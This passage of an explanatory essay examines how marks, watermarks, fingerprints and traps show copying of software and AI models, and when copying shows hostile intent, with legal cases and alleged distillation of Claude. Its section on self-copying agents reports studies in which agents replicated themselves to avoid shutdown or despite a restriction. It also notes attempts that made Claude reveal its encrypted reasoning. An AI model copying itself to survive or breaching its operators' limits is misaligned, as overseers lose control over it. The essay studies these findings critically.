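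Developers can defend their own models by training them on adversarial examples. In one test, this reduced the innocent model's score from 94% to 32.5% and its accuracy from 86% to 83%. Training took 3 to 30 times as long. The score was still above the 29% moderate threshold for the scheme of Adi and colleagues, so an innocent developer could train a model this way and still lose the dispute.

### Proofs that keep the mark secret

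Owners also need to prove a claim without revealing the mark, since a fingerprint shown in court may be useless afterwards. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An owner could in principle use one to prove that a suspect model gives the planted answers to the questions in an earlier commitment, without showing the judge the questions.

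The owner's questions are harder to keep secret when the suspect runs the model on their own server, because the suspect can record any that the owner sends through the public service. To keep them hidden, someone with access to the suspect's weights would have to help produce the proof, and a copier has no reason to volunteer.

A proof also certifies only the statement it covers. Liu and colleagues examine this problem for *verifiable computation*, a related technique for proving that somebody ran a particular calculation correctly. An accuser could use it to prove that they followed the rules for making a mark. But the accuser chooses the inputs before the calculation starts, so the proof doesn't cover that choice. An accuser who chooses adversarial images can still produce a valid proof for the steps that follow.

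When a scheme derives its evidence from a finished model, the proof must include that model's training to cover the whole process. Otherwise the accuser can manipulate the model to produce the evidence they want. Liu and colleagues describe the overhead of including the training as overwhelming.

An owner might instead prove that they did the training. In a scheme called *proof of learning*, the owner saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used between them, so that a judge can repeat the steps. A thief who took only the finished model doesn't have these records. But the scheme requires the stolen model to be identical to the owner's, so a thief can escape it by changing the model slightly. Other researchers have shown how to forge the records with less work than the original training took.

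### Planting a real mark

In a false claim, the suspect's system never contained the owner's mark. A system can also contain the mark without being a copy, if somebody added it. Suppose a contractor who knows about the parcel firm's extra penny goes to work for a rival and enters 1,207 pence as a correction to the rival's prices. The rival now quotes the planted price, although nobody there has copied the program.

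The defences against false claims don't help here. The firm committed to the penny years ago, unrelated programs don't quote it, and a judge who repeats the test gets the same result. A zero-knowledge proof would also be valid. The evidence correctly shows that the mark is present, but it is misleading about how the mark got there.

Planting also limits what a small probability of coincidence can prove. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the models an owner tests are copies, that 1 in 1,000 belong to framed developers, and that all of these test positive. About 1 in 11 positive results then points to an innocent developer. Reducing the chance of an accidental match from one in a million to one in a trillion hardly changes this, because the framed developers' matches aren't accidents.

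How easily someone can plant a mark depends partly on who can make one. In Cohen and colleagues' scheme, anyone can read a mark, but adding one requires a secret. Most marks in AI systems offer less protection. Anyone who learns a fingerprint's questions and answers can train them into another model or slip them into its training data. Planting a watermark doesn't even require learning the secret, since text bought from the owner's model already contains the watermark.

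The owner can best guard against mistaking planted marks for copying by keeping most marks secret. Suppose a lawsuit reveals 20 of an owner's 1,000 pairs of questions and answers, and someone plants those 20 in a competitor's model to frame the competitor. If the owner then tests with the other 980, a real copy should still give many of the owner's answers, while the framed model should give almost none. This doesn't help if the framer has the complete marked model and puts a copy on the competitor's server. The test will correctly identify the copy, but only other records, such as server logs and the history of changes to the competitor's code, can show who put it there.

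### The schemes compared

The table includes methods that prevent or penalise copying as well as those that detect it. When a scheme identifies a recipient or an account, someone else may have done the copying.

| Scheme | What it detects | Does it name a copier? | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap streets and other planted errors | Data that came from the marked source, directly or through others | No | Checking the data against the real world |
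| Quantum copy protection | Nothing, since it aims to prevent a second working program | No | Learning the function from its answers |
| Copy detection with a quantum banknote | A second package that passes the check | Only the buyer of the package, if the seller kept records | Users who never ask for the check |
| Secure enclave | Nothing, since it aims to keep the program out of reach | No | Flaws in the chip, or leaked manufacturer's keys |
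| Provable marks in cryptographic programs | A working program derived from the marked one | Only if each recipient has a different mark | Nothing efficient, within the proof's assumptions, but few kinds of program qualify |
| Tracing code | Which recipient's copy leaked | The recipient | More colluders than the code allows for, or theft from the recipient |
| Keys that expose the sharer's private data | Nothing directly, since sharing carries its own penalty | The registered holder, to whoever receives the key | Sharing the content instead of the key |
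| Secret sharing with snitching | Reconstruction of the secret before the agreed date | Yes, if a colluder informs | Colluders who stay silent, or one party that controls enough shares |
| Model fingerprint or stain | A model that descends from the marked one | Only if each recipient has a different mark | Removal, private use or distillation |
| Weight comparison | Two models with a common origin | No | Keeping the weights private, or distillation |
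| Watermark in a model's answers | Text from the model, and sometimes a student trained on it | Only the account, if each has its own key | Rewriting the text, or mixing several teachers |
| Traps in published text | A model trained on the text | No | Filtering the training data |
| Decoy files and logins | Someone opening or using a decoy | Sometimes a login or internet address | Taking only the file the intruder wants |
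| Re-running a model's answers | Weights hidden in the answers | The machine and the receiving account | Getting the weights out another way |
| Monitoring customers' requests | Patterns typical of distillation | The account, and sometimes an organisation | Resellers, or transcripts of other people's ordinary use |

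## Whether copying shows hostile intent

Suppose the parcel firm has established that one of its engineers copied the pricing program. Whether he is hostile depends partly on how much more often hostile engineers copy the program than other engineers do. In terms of odds,

odds of hostility after the copying = odds before × P(copying | hostile) / P(copying | not hostile).

The fraction on the right is called the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose 1 engineer in 200 is hostile, so the odds start at 1 to 199. Suppose also that a hostile engineer has an 80% chance of copying the program in a given year, while the others have a 20% chance because their work sometimes requires it. The ratio is then 4, and copying raises the odds to 4 to 199, or a probability of about 2%. If the firm treated everyone who copied the program as hostile, it would be wrong about 49 times in 50.

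Now suppose the firm moves the program to a server where ordinary work never requires a copy. If only 0.1% of the other engineers still copy it, and half of the hostile ones give up, a hostile engineer is 400 times as likely as another engineer to copy it, and the probability that a copier is hostile is 67%. These figures are invented, but they show that how strongly copying suggests hostility depends on how often people copy for innocent reasons.

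### Innocent explanations

"Innocent" here means only that the copier isn't hostile. Some of the people in the table may still have broken a rule.

| Explanation | What happened | Records that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | A nightly job saved the program along with everything else on the disk | The backup schedule, and other files saved at the same time |
| Caching | Software kept a temporary copy to avoid fetching the file again | The copy's location, and no sign that anyone opened it |
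| Research | Someone copied a model to test its accuracy or safety | A study plan, or letters to the owner |
| Interoperability work | A developer studied the program to make another one work with it | A product that connects to the original instead of replacing it |
| Misread permission | A contractor thought the licence covered a second machine | An ambiguous contract, and no attempt to hide the copy |
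| Compromised account | A stranger used a customer's stolen password | Logins from unfamiliar addresses |
| Bought data | A developer trained a model on answers that a vendor had collected | Invoices, and the same data in other buyers' hands |

An engineer who copied the system with hostile intent would also say that he was making a backup, so records from before the dispute are much better evidence of intent than his explanation.

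The last two explanations matter most for AI models. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the services that resell access to Claude often use login credentials stolen from legitimate companies. The account behind a suspicious request may therefore belong to a victim. The report also alleges that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. A buyer of such data might not know where it came from, though that is harder to believe of SenseTime, because Anthropic says the company also used Claude to write its distillation software.

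### From an alarm to a copier

An owner often starts with only an alarm, and has to work out whether any copying took place. Suppose that 1 customer in 1,000 is copying a model. A test catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Out of a million customers, 1,000 are copiers and the test flags 900 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 999,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged customer is a copier is

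P(copier | flag) = 900 / (900 + 999) ≈ 47%.

The inputs are illustrative. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%, but that rate is per request rather than per customer. The next table shows how the answer changes with each input.

| Copiers among customers | Copiers caught | Others wrongly flagged | Flagged customers who are copiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 47% |
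| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 8% |

Catching every copier hardly helps, but cutting false alarms tenfold makes a flag fairly convincing. Similarly, Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, false alarms limit the usefulness of intrusion-detection software more than missed intrusions do. The *base-rate fallacy* is the mistake of judging an alarm by the quality of the test while ignoring how rare its target is. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that people in the field still misjudge what counts as a low false-alarm rate. He recalls that the data-mining detectors of Axelsson's time were never practical because none got below 1 in 1,000, the rate in the first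 row (the paper prints 10³, presumably for 10⁻³).

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes rules based on waiting times as a compromise. The harm done by acting too early depends on what the owner does to flagged customers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises advice from three US security agencies, which includes moving suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them. With the numbers in the first row, just over half of the customers treated this way would be innocent, and they wouldn't know they had anything to appeal against.

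A second signal can make the case much stronger if it is independent of the first. The agencies' warning signs include around-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum. Suppose that 80% of copiers and 2% of other customers use the model around the clock. The likelihood ratio is then 40, so a flagged customer who also does this has a 97% probability of being a copier.

But the customers whom the first test wrongly flags may mostly be businesses with automated jobs that often run nonstop. If 40% of these customers also use the model around the clock, the ratio drops to 2 and the probability to 64%. The owner has to measure how common round-the-clock use is among the customers wrongly flagged by the first test, because measuring it among all customers would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

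### From a copier to a hostile copier

Even a certain finding of copying leaves a second probability to estimate:

P(hostile | evidence) = P(copier | evidence) × P(hostile | copier, evidence).

If there is a 97% probability that a system was copied, and 60% of such copiers are hostile, the probability of hostility is 58%. Better marks improve only the evidence of copying. The extra penny that marks the parcel program appears in both a stolen copy and a forgotten backup, so it can't help the firm tell them apart.

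The second factor depends mainly on what else the copier did. Even the accusers in the distillation disputes don't treat copying a model's abilities as hostile in itself. Anthropic notes that AI developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), the advisory behind the warning signs above, calls distillation a legitimate and useful technique. To support the word "malicious", it describes companies that use proxies to get around geographic restrictions, breach the terms of use, spread requests over many providers to avoid detection, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

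If the agencies have their facts right, this conduct is good evidence that the companies knew the owners objected. Their advisory also says the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that China's foreign ministry told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", a general denial that doesn't explain the accounts.

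Neither side's statements establish what the companies wanted. Commercial rivalry would be enough to explain the campaigns, and it isn't confined to Chinese companies. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train the models of his company, xAI.

### Barriers that nobody crosses by accident

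Copying is the strongest evidence of hostility when it requires crossing a barrier that people can't cross by mistake. Suppose the parcel firm keeps its program encrypted, shows a notice forbidding copying whenever someone opens it, and provides no way to export it. The only way to get a copy is to extract the key from a chip. Backup software can't do that, and an engineer who does it can't plausibly claim that he misread his contract. The probability of an innocent copy falls almost to zero, so the likelihood ratio becomes very large.

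In some of the alleged attacks on Claude, the copier must have realised that Anthropic was withholding something. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved Claude's encrypted reasoning, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn it back into readable text. It says another laboratory tried 12,000 tricks to the same end.

The argument is sound about what the copier knew, but the evidence comes from crossing the barrier, not from the copy. An engineer who extracted the key but lost his nerve before copying anything would have shown the same knowledge. If he did make a copy, it would be identical to the firm's own backup. An ordinary lock with a reliable log could therefore provide the same evidence as a program that physically cannot be duplicated.

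The barrier also provides evidence about only the first person to cross it. If the engineer passes on the decrypted program, the next holder has no key to extract and may never see the notice. Within a company, the manager who orders the training data, the programmer who collects it and the reseller who accepts the terms of use may be three different people, so evidence of what one knew doesn't establish what the others knew.

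Concealment can have other explanations. A student in China who uses a reseller to get Claude's help with an essay is hiding their location, and may well know that this breaks Anthropic's rules, but isn't copying the model. A false identity is evidence that someone has something to hide, but the owner needs other evidence, such as the content of the requests, to show what.

A copier can also know that copying is forbidden without wanting to do harm. A researcher might extract the key to prove that the chip is flawed and report the flaw to the manufacturer. An engineer might copy the tariff to show a regulator that his firm overcharges rural customers. A rival that takes the program to improve its own prices may wish nobody any harm, but it does have hostile intent as defined at the start, because it knowingly takes what the owner withholds. If "hostile" covers this rival, the barrier argument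 comes close to succeeding, but its conclusion is only that the copier took something it knew it wasn't supposed to have, which is much less alarming than the word "hostile" suggests.

Evidence of the copier's purpose has to come from what it did before and after the copying. For example, Anthropic alleges that MiniMax secretly set up a reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax used it to collect conversations for training. The hidden ownership makes that plausible, but MiniMax could also have set up the reseller to profit from selling access to popular American models.

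Anthropic makes a weaker inference about Xiaomi, that it may have offered a free trial of its own model to gather conversations to run through Claude. Anthropic points out that most of the copying began as the trial was ending. But Xiaomi would have had the most conversations to use by then, whether or not it had planned the copying from the start.

### How traps change who gets caught

Once people know about a trap, careful copiers avoid it. Finding a mark in a copy can then be evidence against hostile intent, because a hostile copier would have been more likely to remove it. Suppose there are 100 hostile copies of a marked program and 100 innocent ones. Hostile copiers remove the mark from 70 of theirs, and 10 of the innocent copies lose it by accident. The mark remains in 30 hostile copies and 90 innocent ones, so a quarter of the marked copies are hostile, compared with half of all copies.

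Copiers can also switch to a system they think is less protected. Anthropic says that Zhipu, which wanted to copy the hacking skills of American models, first tried Claude Fable. Its employees eventually gave up and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. This is Anthropic's account of a competitor it accuses, but the behaviour is to be expected.

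A successful safeguard can therefore make its alarms less reliable. If 90% of the copiers in the earlier example leave, about 1 customer in 10,000 is still copying. The test is as accurate as before, but the probability that a flagged customer is a copier falls from 47% to 8%. An owner who treats flagged customers as severely as before will mostly punish innocent people.

Announcing a trap gives its owner better evidence of what a copier knew, but it catches fewer of the people the owner most wants to catch. A secret trap avoids this problem but, like the hidden text traps for AI models, provides little such evidence.

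Selection is only a tendency, and some copiers don't bother to be careful. The fixed instruction that Alibaba allegedly used made its requests easy to spot, but when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A copier who loses only cheap accounts when caught has little reason to hide well.

### When a penalty deters

For a copier who weighs costs against benefits, a threat works if

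chance of detection × chance of proof × penalty > gain,

where the chance of proof is the chance that the owner can prove the case after detecting the copy. Suppose a rival would gain £100,000 from the parcel program, with a 30% chance of detection and a 40% chance of proof. The rival can expect to pay the penalty 12% of the time, so the penalty has to exceed about £833,000. If the rival keeps its copy private and the chance of detection is only 1%, the penalty has to exceed £25 million, which would bankrupt many small firms several times over.

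Punishing innocent people also weakens deterrence, because avoiding copying then offers less protection. If the rival faced a 2% chance of the same penalty without copying, copying would raise its risk by only 10 percentage points, and the penalty would have to exceed £1 million to deter it. An owner who lowers the standard of proof to catch more copiers therefore gains less deterrence than the formula implies.

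The threat of exposure works only if the copier believes they might be caught, so it has no effect on someone who expects never to be caught or doesn't realise that they are copying. It also fails against people with nothing to lose and organisations beyond the reach of any court that would punish them. A government that sees a model as strategically important may consider a copy worth any penalty the owner could obtain.

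Public accusation seems to have deterred little. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot in February, and by its count they sent Claude more than 35 million further exchanges between May and July, though they might have sent even more without the accusation. The only company Anthropic describes as backing off is Zhipu, which moved away from Fable after safeguards made the copying work badly. Such safeguards directly reduce what a copier gains, so they can work even on one who fears no penalty, although Zhipu then turned to other models.

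### AI systems that copy themselves

An AI system can also be the copier. An *agent* is an AI model connected to tools that let it act, for instance by running commands on a computer. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 agents built on openly available models. In each of ten trials, an agent had to start a separate, working copy of itself on another machine. Eleven agents succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded in 70% of trials.

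The researchers' instruction to the agents began "Replicate yourself as a new running instance" and included the login details for the other machine. An agent that succeeded had followed its orders, so the result is evidence of ability but not of hostility. If a thief had given the same order to steal a model, the hostile intent would have been the thief's. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can make copies that persist across different computing environments, also measures ability, and it found significant obstacles.

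Pan and colleagues also report cases in which an agent copied itself without being told to. In one scenario, an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that humans meant to shut it down, and copied itself to survive. These cases are more direct evidence about motive than copying on instruction. However, the scenario was built to produce such behaviour, so they show that it can happen but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

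Other researchers have tested agents that had a reason to copy themselves but no instruction to do so. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) calls a decision to copy in such cases "autonomous intent", meaning that it came from the agent's reading of the situation and not from a command. This is a much weaker idea than hostile intent, since a simple rule that adds servers when traffic rises would also act without a new command.

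Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, used such tests to separate copying from excessive copying. Their agents ran an online service. In the first test, the service became overloaded, and running more instances was a sensible remedy. In a variation, the instructions also barred the agent from using or interfering with any of the shared computing resources. In another test, an automatic process kept shutting instances down, and the agent had to keep the service available. Each percentage comes from ten trials, and "excess" means that the agent made more copies than the task required.

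| Model | Overload: copied itself | Overload: excess copies | Resource use forbidden: copied itself | Instances shut down: excess copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 100% | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | – | 0% |

In the overload test, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both copied themselves every time. Claude made 20 copies in total, exactly what the task needed, and Qwen made 66. An observer who knew only that each had copied itself couldn't have told them apart. But when the automatic process was removing instances, Claude made excess copies in nine out of ten trials, while Qwen made none. The excess therefore doesn't show a fixed disposition in either model.

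Zhang and colleagues interpret the shutdown test as survival pressure, but the agent had instructions to keep its service continuously available. Making too many copies could be a clumsy attempt to obey. The Claude models and o4-mini also ran on their developers' servers, so their "copies" were extra instances of the service that called the same model, and no weights were copied. Pan and colleagues mainly chose openly available models because a copy that depends on the developer's server stops working when the developer turns that server off.

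The variation with forbidden resources comes closest to a barrier with clear notice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself and o4-mini mostly stopped, while Qwen3-32B hardly changed. According to the paper, the Claude models complied perfectly, but its results show Claude Sonnet 4 still copying itself in every trial. When the instructions also threatened to shut the agent down if it failed, o4-mini's copying rate rose from 20% to 30%. The paper treats this as a sign that survival pressure can override a restriction, but the difference is a single trial.

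Even an agent that ignored the restriction had conflicting orders, because it was supposed to fix the overload without using the resources that would fix it. Breaking one order to carry out another may be dangerous, and an owner would want to prevent it, but it doesn't by itself show hostility. Researchers would need evidence closer to what they would want for a human copier, such as an agent copying itself when its task gave it no reason to and then hiding the copy from its operators.

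## How courts and governments treat marks, locks and copying

A court considers separately whether the defendant copied, whether the law forbade the copying, and what the defendant knew or intended, even when a mark seems to settle all three. The parcel firm's extra penny might persuade a judge that a rival copied the tariff, but the rival could still win because copyright doesn't protect a method of calculating prices. For many claims, the judge wouldn't need to consider the rival's motives.

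### Invented listings, streets and apostrophes

In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), Rural, a Kansas telephone company, had put fictitious listings in its white pages to catch copiers. Feist, which published a directory for a larger area, asked for a licence to use Rural's listings and took them when Rural refused. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four of the fictitious ones. These four proved the copying, but the US Supreme Court ruled for Feist because Rural had no copyright in what Feist took. Copyright protects only original expression, whereas names and telephone numbers are facts, and putting them in alphabetical order takes no creativity.

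A federal court in New York held in *Nester's Map & Guide v. Hagstrom Map* (1992) that copyright does not protect an invented entry presented as fact, even though it protects fiction. The dispute was between publishers of guides for taxi drivers. If such entries were protected, nobody could safely reuse a list of facts, since any of them might be invented.

European law gives a database's owner more protection. The European Union's Database Directive of 1996 protects a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data, even if the data are plain facts. But in *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), the European Court of Justice ruled that money spent on creating the data does not count towards that investment. A telephone company that assigns its own numbers might therefore still lose, while a firm that paid to collect and check other companies' numbers might win.

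The problem for the lyrics website Genius was that other people owned the lyrics it published. It arranged straight and curly apostrophes in its lyrics to spell "red handed" in Morse code, then found the pattern in lyrics that Google displayed for more than 100 songs. Google had got them from a supplier, LyricFind, which said its staff might unknowingly have taken Genius's versions from another source.

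Genius couldn't sue for copyright infringement, because songwriters and music publishers own the lyrics. It relied mainly on its terms of service, which forbade commercial copying. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that this contract claim was essentially a copyright claim, so federal copyright law overrode it. The apostrophes therefore didn't help Genius, though they were good evidence of where the lyrics came from. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

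### Needless code in Atari's games

An owner can use planted or accidental oddities to win a case if they have a right in what the copier took. Nintendo's 1980s game console would not run a cartridge unless a program in the cartridge exchanged the right signals with one in the console. Atari Games tried and failed to work out the program by monitoring the signals and examining the chips. It then got a copy of the program from the US Copyright Office by falsely claiming that it needed one to defend a lawsuit, and used the copy to write its own unlocking program.

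In *Atari Games v. Nintendo* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction against Atari. Atari's program reproduced instructions from Nintendo's that weren't needed to unlock the console. A programmer who only wanted to unlock it would have had no reason to write them, so they were strong evidence of copying. They also helped show infringement, because copyright can protect parts of a program that its function doesn't dictate.

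The court accepted that taking a program apart to understand its ideas can be *fair use*, the American exception that permits some unauthorised copying. But Atari couldn't claim fair use for the copy it had obtained by lying. That lie was much stronger evidence of Atari's state of mind than the needless instructions were, since a contractor might have copied those without telling anyone.

### A lock that accused the copier

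Sega's lock came closer to making copiers expose themselves. Its Genesis III console searched each cartridge for the letters S-E-G-A at a particular place. If it found them, it ran the game and displayed, for about three seconds, a notice that Sega had produced or licensed it. An unlicensed competitor had to include the letters to make its game run, and so appeared to claim a licence it didn't have.

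Accolade, an independent publisher, bought a Sega console and some cartridges, studied their code, and wrote a manual describing what a game needed to run. Its programmers used the manual to write new games, which included the letters "SEGA". Sega sued for trademark and copyright infringement.

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court held that Accolade's copying of Sega's code to study it was fair use, because Accolade had a legitimate reason and no other way to reach the parts that copyright doesn't protect. On the trademark claim, the court held Sega primarily responsible for any confusion, because Sega's console displayed the false notice. Accolade had to use the letters to make its games compatible, since they worked as a key.

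The lock forced a competitor to display the mark, but the display didn't show whether the competitor was dishonest. Accolade and Atari both wanted to sell games for another company's console, and they differed mainly in how they had obtained the code.

### Where knowledge and intent matter

US law asks different questions about the copier's state of mind depending on the claim:

| Claim under US law | What the copier must have known or intended | Consequence |
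|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Nothing | Usually $750 to $30,000 per work, if the owner chooses fixed damages |
| Wilful copyright infringement | Knew it was infringing, or recklessly ignored the possibility | Up to $150,000 per work |
| Bypassing a lock on a copyrighted work (section 1201) | Nothing, for a civil claim | Damages, which a court may reduce for an innocent violator |
| Removing copyright information (section 1202) | Removed it intentionally, and knew or should have known that this would help infringement | Damages |
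| Acquiring a trade secret improperly | Knew or had reason to know that someone used improper means | Damages or an injunction |
| Criminal theft of trade secrets | Meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and meant or knew that the owner would be harmed | Up to 10 years in prison |
| Economic espionage | Meant or knew that it would benefit a foreign government or its agents | Up to 15 years in prison |

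Section 1202 deals most directly with marks, but it covers only *copyright management information*, such as the name of a work's author or owner. The parcel firm's extra penny wouldn't qualify, but a hidden watermark that identifies the owner might. The ban on removing this information applies only to intentional removal, so it wouldn't cover a watermark that a developer's data-cleaning software stripped out by accident.

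The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how much more evidence the last row requires. Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of Google's confidential information to a personal account over about a year. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the theft verdicts in August but threw out the espionage verdicts because there was too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew he would.

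Prosecutors had evidence beyond the copying itself. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding stressed China's national AI policies to investors and applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government, writing that he planned to help China obtain internationally competitive computing power. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Atkins's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (2026). The judge later sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage charges.

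Nobody in the case needed a watermark to show where the documents came from, and one would have done nothing for the espionage charges.

### Studying a product and rebuilding it

Whether copying breaks trade secret law depends on how the copier learned the secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means. It expressly permits independent discovery and *reverse engineering*, which means working out how a product functions by examining it. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive also allows people to study and test a product they obtained lawfully, unless they have validly agreed not to.

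Copying what a program does can be lawful in one country and lead to large damages in another. World Programming, a British company, bought licences for statistical software made by the American company SAS. It studied how the software behaved and wrote a competing program without seeing SAS's source code. In 2012 the European Court of Justice held that copyright doesn't protect what a program does, and that a licensee may observe and test it to learn the underlying ideas whatever the licence says. World Programming largely won in the English courts. But in 2017 a US appeals court upheld an award of about $79 million against it for breaking the licence and for obtaining it by fraud, after a jury found that it had accepted terms it didn't intend to keep.

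Companies can reduce the risk of a copyright claim with *clean-room development*, which makers of IBM-compatible computers used in the early 1980s:

1. One team studies the original and writes a description of what it does.
2. A lawyer checks that the description contains none of the original's code or other protected expression.
3. A second team, whose members have never seen the original code, writes a new program from the description.
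4. The company keeps records of who saw what and when.

Copyright infringement requires copying, so a program that the second team wrote independently doesn't infringe, even if some of it matches. The company may need the records to explain a match years later.

A mark can survive a clean-room rewrite, in which one team describes what the original program does and a second team writes a new program from that description. If the description includes the parcel program's one wrong price, the second team will reproduce that price without copying any code. Needless instructions like those in Atari's program shouldn't survive, because a description of the original's behaviour wouldn't include them. An owner who wants evidence of copied code is therefore better off planting marks that don't affect the program's behaviour, although these are the marks that obfuscation can erase.

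AI coding tools make the separation harder to prove. The second team's members can swear they never saw the original, but their coding assistant may have been trained on it. This is most likely if the code is public, as with open-source software. Even the assistant's developer may not know whether the original was in the training data, or whether a particular line of the assistant's output came from it. If the same assistant both reads the original and writes the replacement, the company has a separate second team only if it keeps the two sessions apart and can show that it did.

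The tools can also make better records than people do. A company could save every instruction and file the assistant received and every draft it produced. Those records would show what the assistant was given during the project, but not what the model had learned before it.

### Distillation under existing law

Anthropic's simplest claim against a company that distilled Claude would be breach of contract, because AI companies' terms commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the answers. The *SAS* case is encouraging for Anthropic, particularly if the customer lied about its identity or plans. The *Genius* case is less encouraging, because a distiller could argue that this ban on reusing text, too, is effectively a copyright claim. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, and a laboratory that buys other people's transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted the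 terms.

Copyright offers even less protection, because probably no one owns a chatbot's answers. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that US copyright law requires a human author. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt doesn't usually make the user an author of the result. Even if an answer were protected, AI companies tend to assign any rights in it to the customer.

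The closest decided case involved text that people had written. Ross Intelligence built a search engine for lawyers, and a contractor supplied it with training questions and answers that drew on Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. In 2025 a Delaware judge held that Ross had infringed copyright in some of the summaries and rejected its fair-use defence, partly because Ross was building a competitor. Ross appealed. To use this ruling against a distiller, an AI company would first have to show that copyright protects its model's answers. It might also find the argument uncomfortable, because US AI companies face lawsuits for training on other people's work without permission or payment (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

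For the same reason, bypassing Claude's protections might not violate section 1201, which covers locks on copyrighted works. If nobody has copyright in Claude's encrypted reasoning, making Claude reveal it may breach a contract without violating this law.

A trade secret claim is more likely to succeed because the owner can point to how much was taken. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the defendants had used software to take more than 43 million insurance quotes from a website in four days. Anyone could get a single quote free, but a federal appeals court held that taking so many by automated means could still be an improper way to acquire the database behind them. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba resemble that conduct far more than a rival's request for three parcel prices does. The functions that are easiest to copy, because they take only a few queries,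 are therefore probably also the least legally risky to copy.

But a model's abilities are harder to define as a secret than a table of insurance premiums. Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the American debate, notes that an owner would struggle to prove the link between particular answers and a competing model's abilities. It adds that prosecutors can't easily use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime law, against people abroad. The Supreme Court also held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone entitled to see information doesn't violate that law by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. That ruling might protect a distiller with an ordinary account, but probably not one with stolen passwords. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy organisation, concludes that these laws are probably insufficient against large state-backed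 campaigns.

### A bill that would let officials infer purpose

Congress has considered filling the gap. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which two members introduced in the US House of Representatives in April, defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also do one of the following:

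- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid using the answers to build another model.

The last condition means that the conduct needn't involve deception. The definition also doesn't require intent to harm the owner. It depends on the purpose of the queries, which officials may infer from all the circumstances, including the queries' volume and pattern, their concentration on particular capabilities, their timing relative to the development of another model, and the coordinated use of several accounts.

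An innocent AI start-up could show the same signals if its engineers used Claude heavily for coding in the months before launching their own model. The House bill excludes training that the owner has authorised. It also requires officials to study the strengths and weaknesses of detection methods. That study would be a good opportunity to measure how often the signals are misleading.

The bill would penalize foreign companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that it would create a public list of attackers. Officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign companies. The president could also freeze their property but wouldn't have to, which leaves room to bargain with a company that stops. Industry groups worry about how much compliance would cost cloud providers.

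The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Huxiu reported in July that the full House had passed it, perhaps mistaking the committee vote for a House vote. The bill apparently hadn't become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it.

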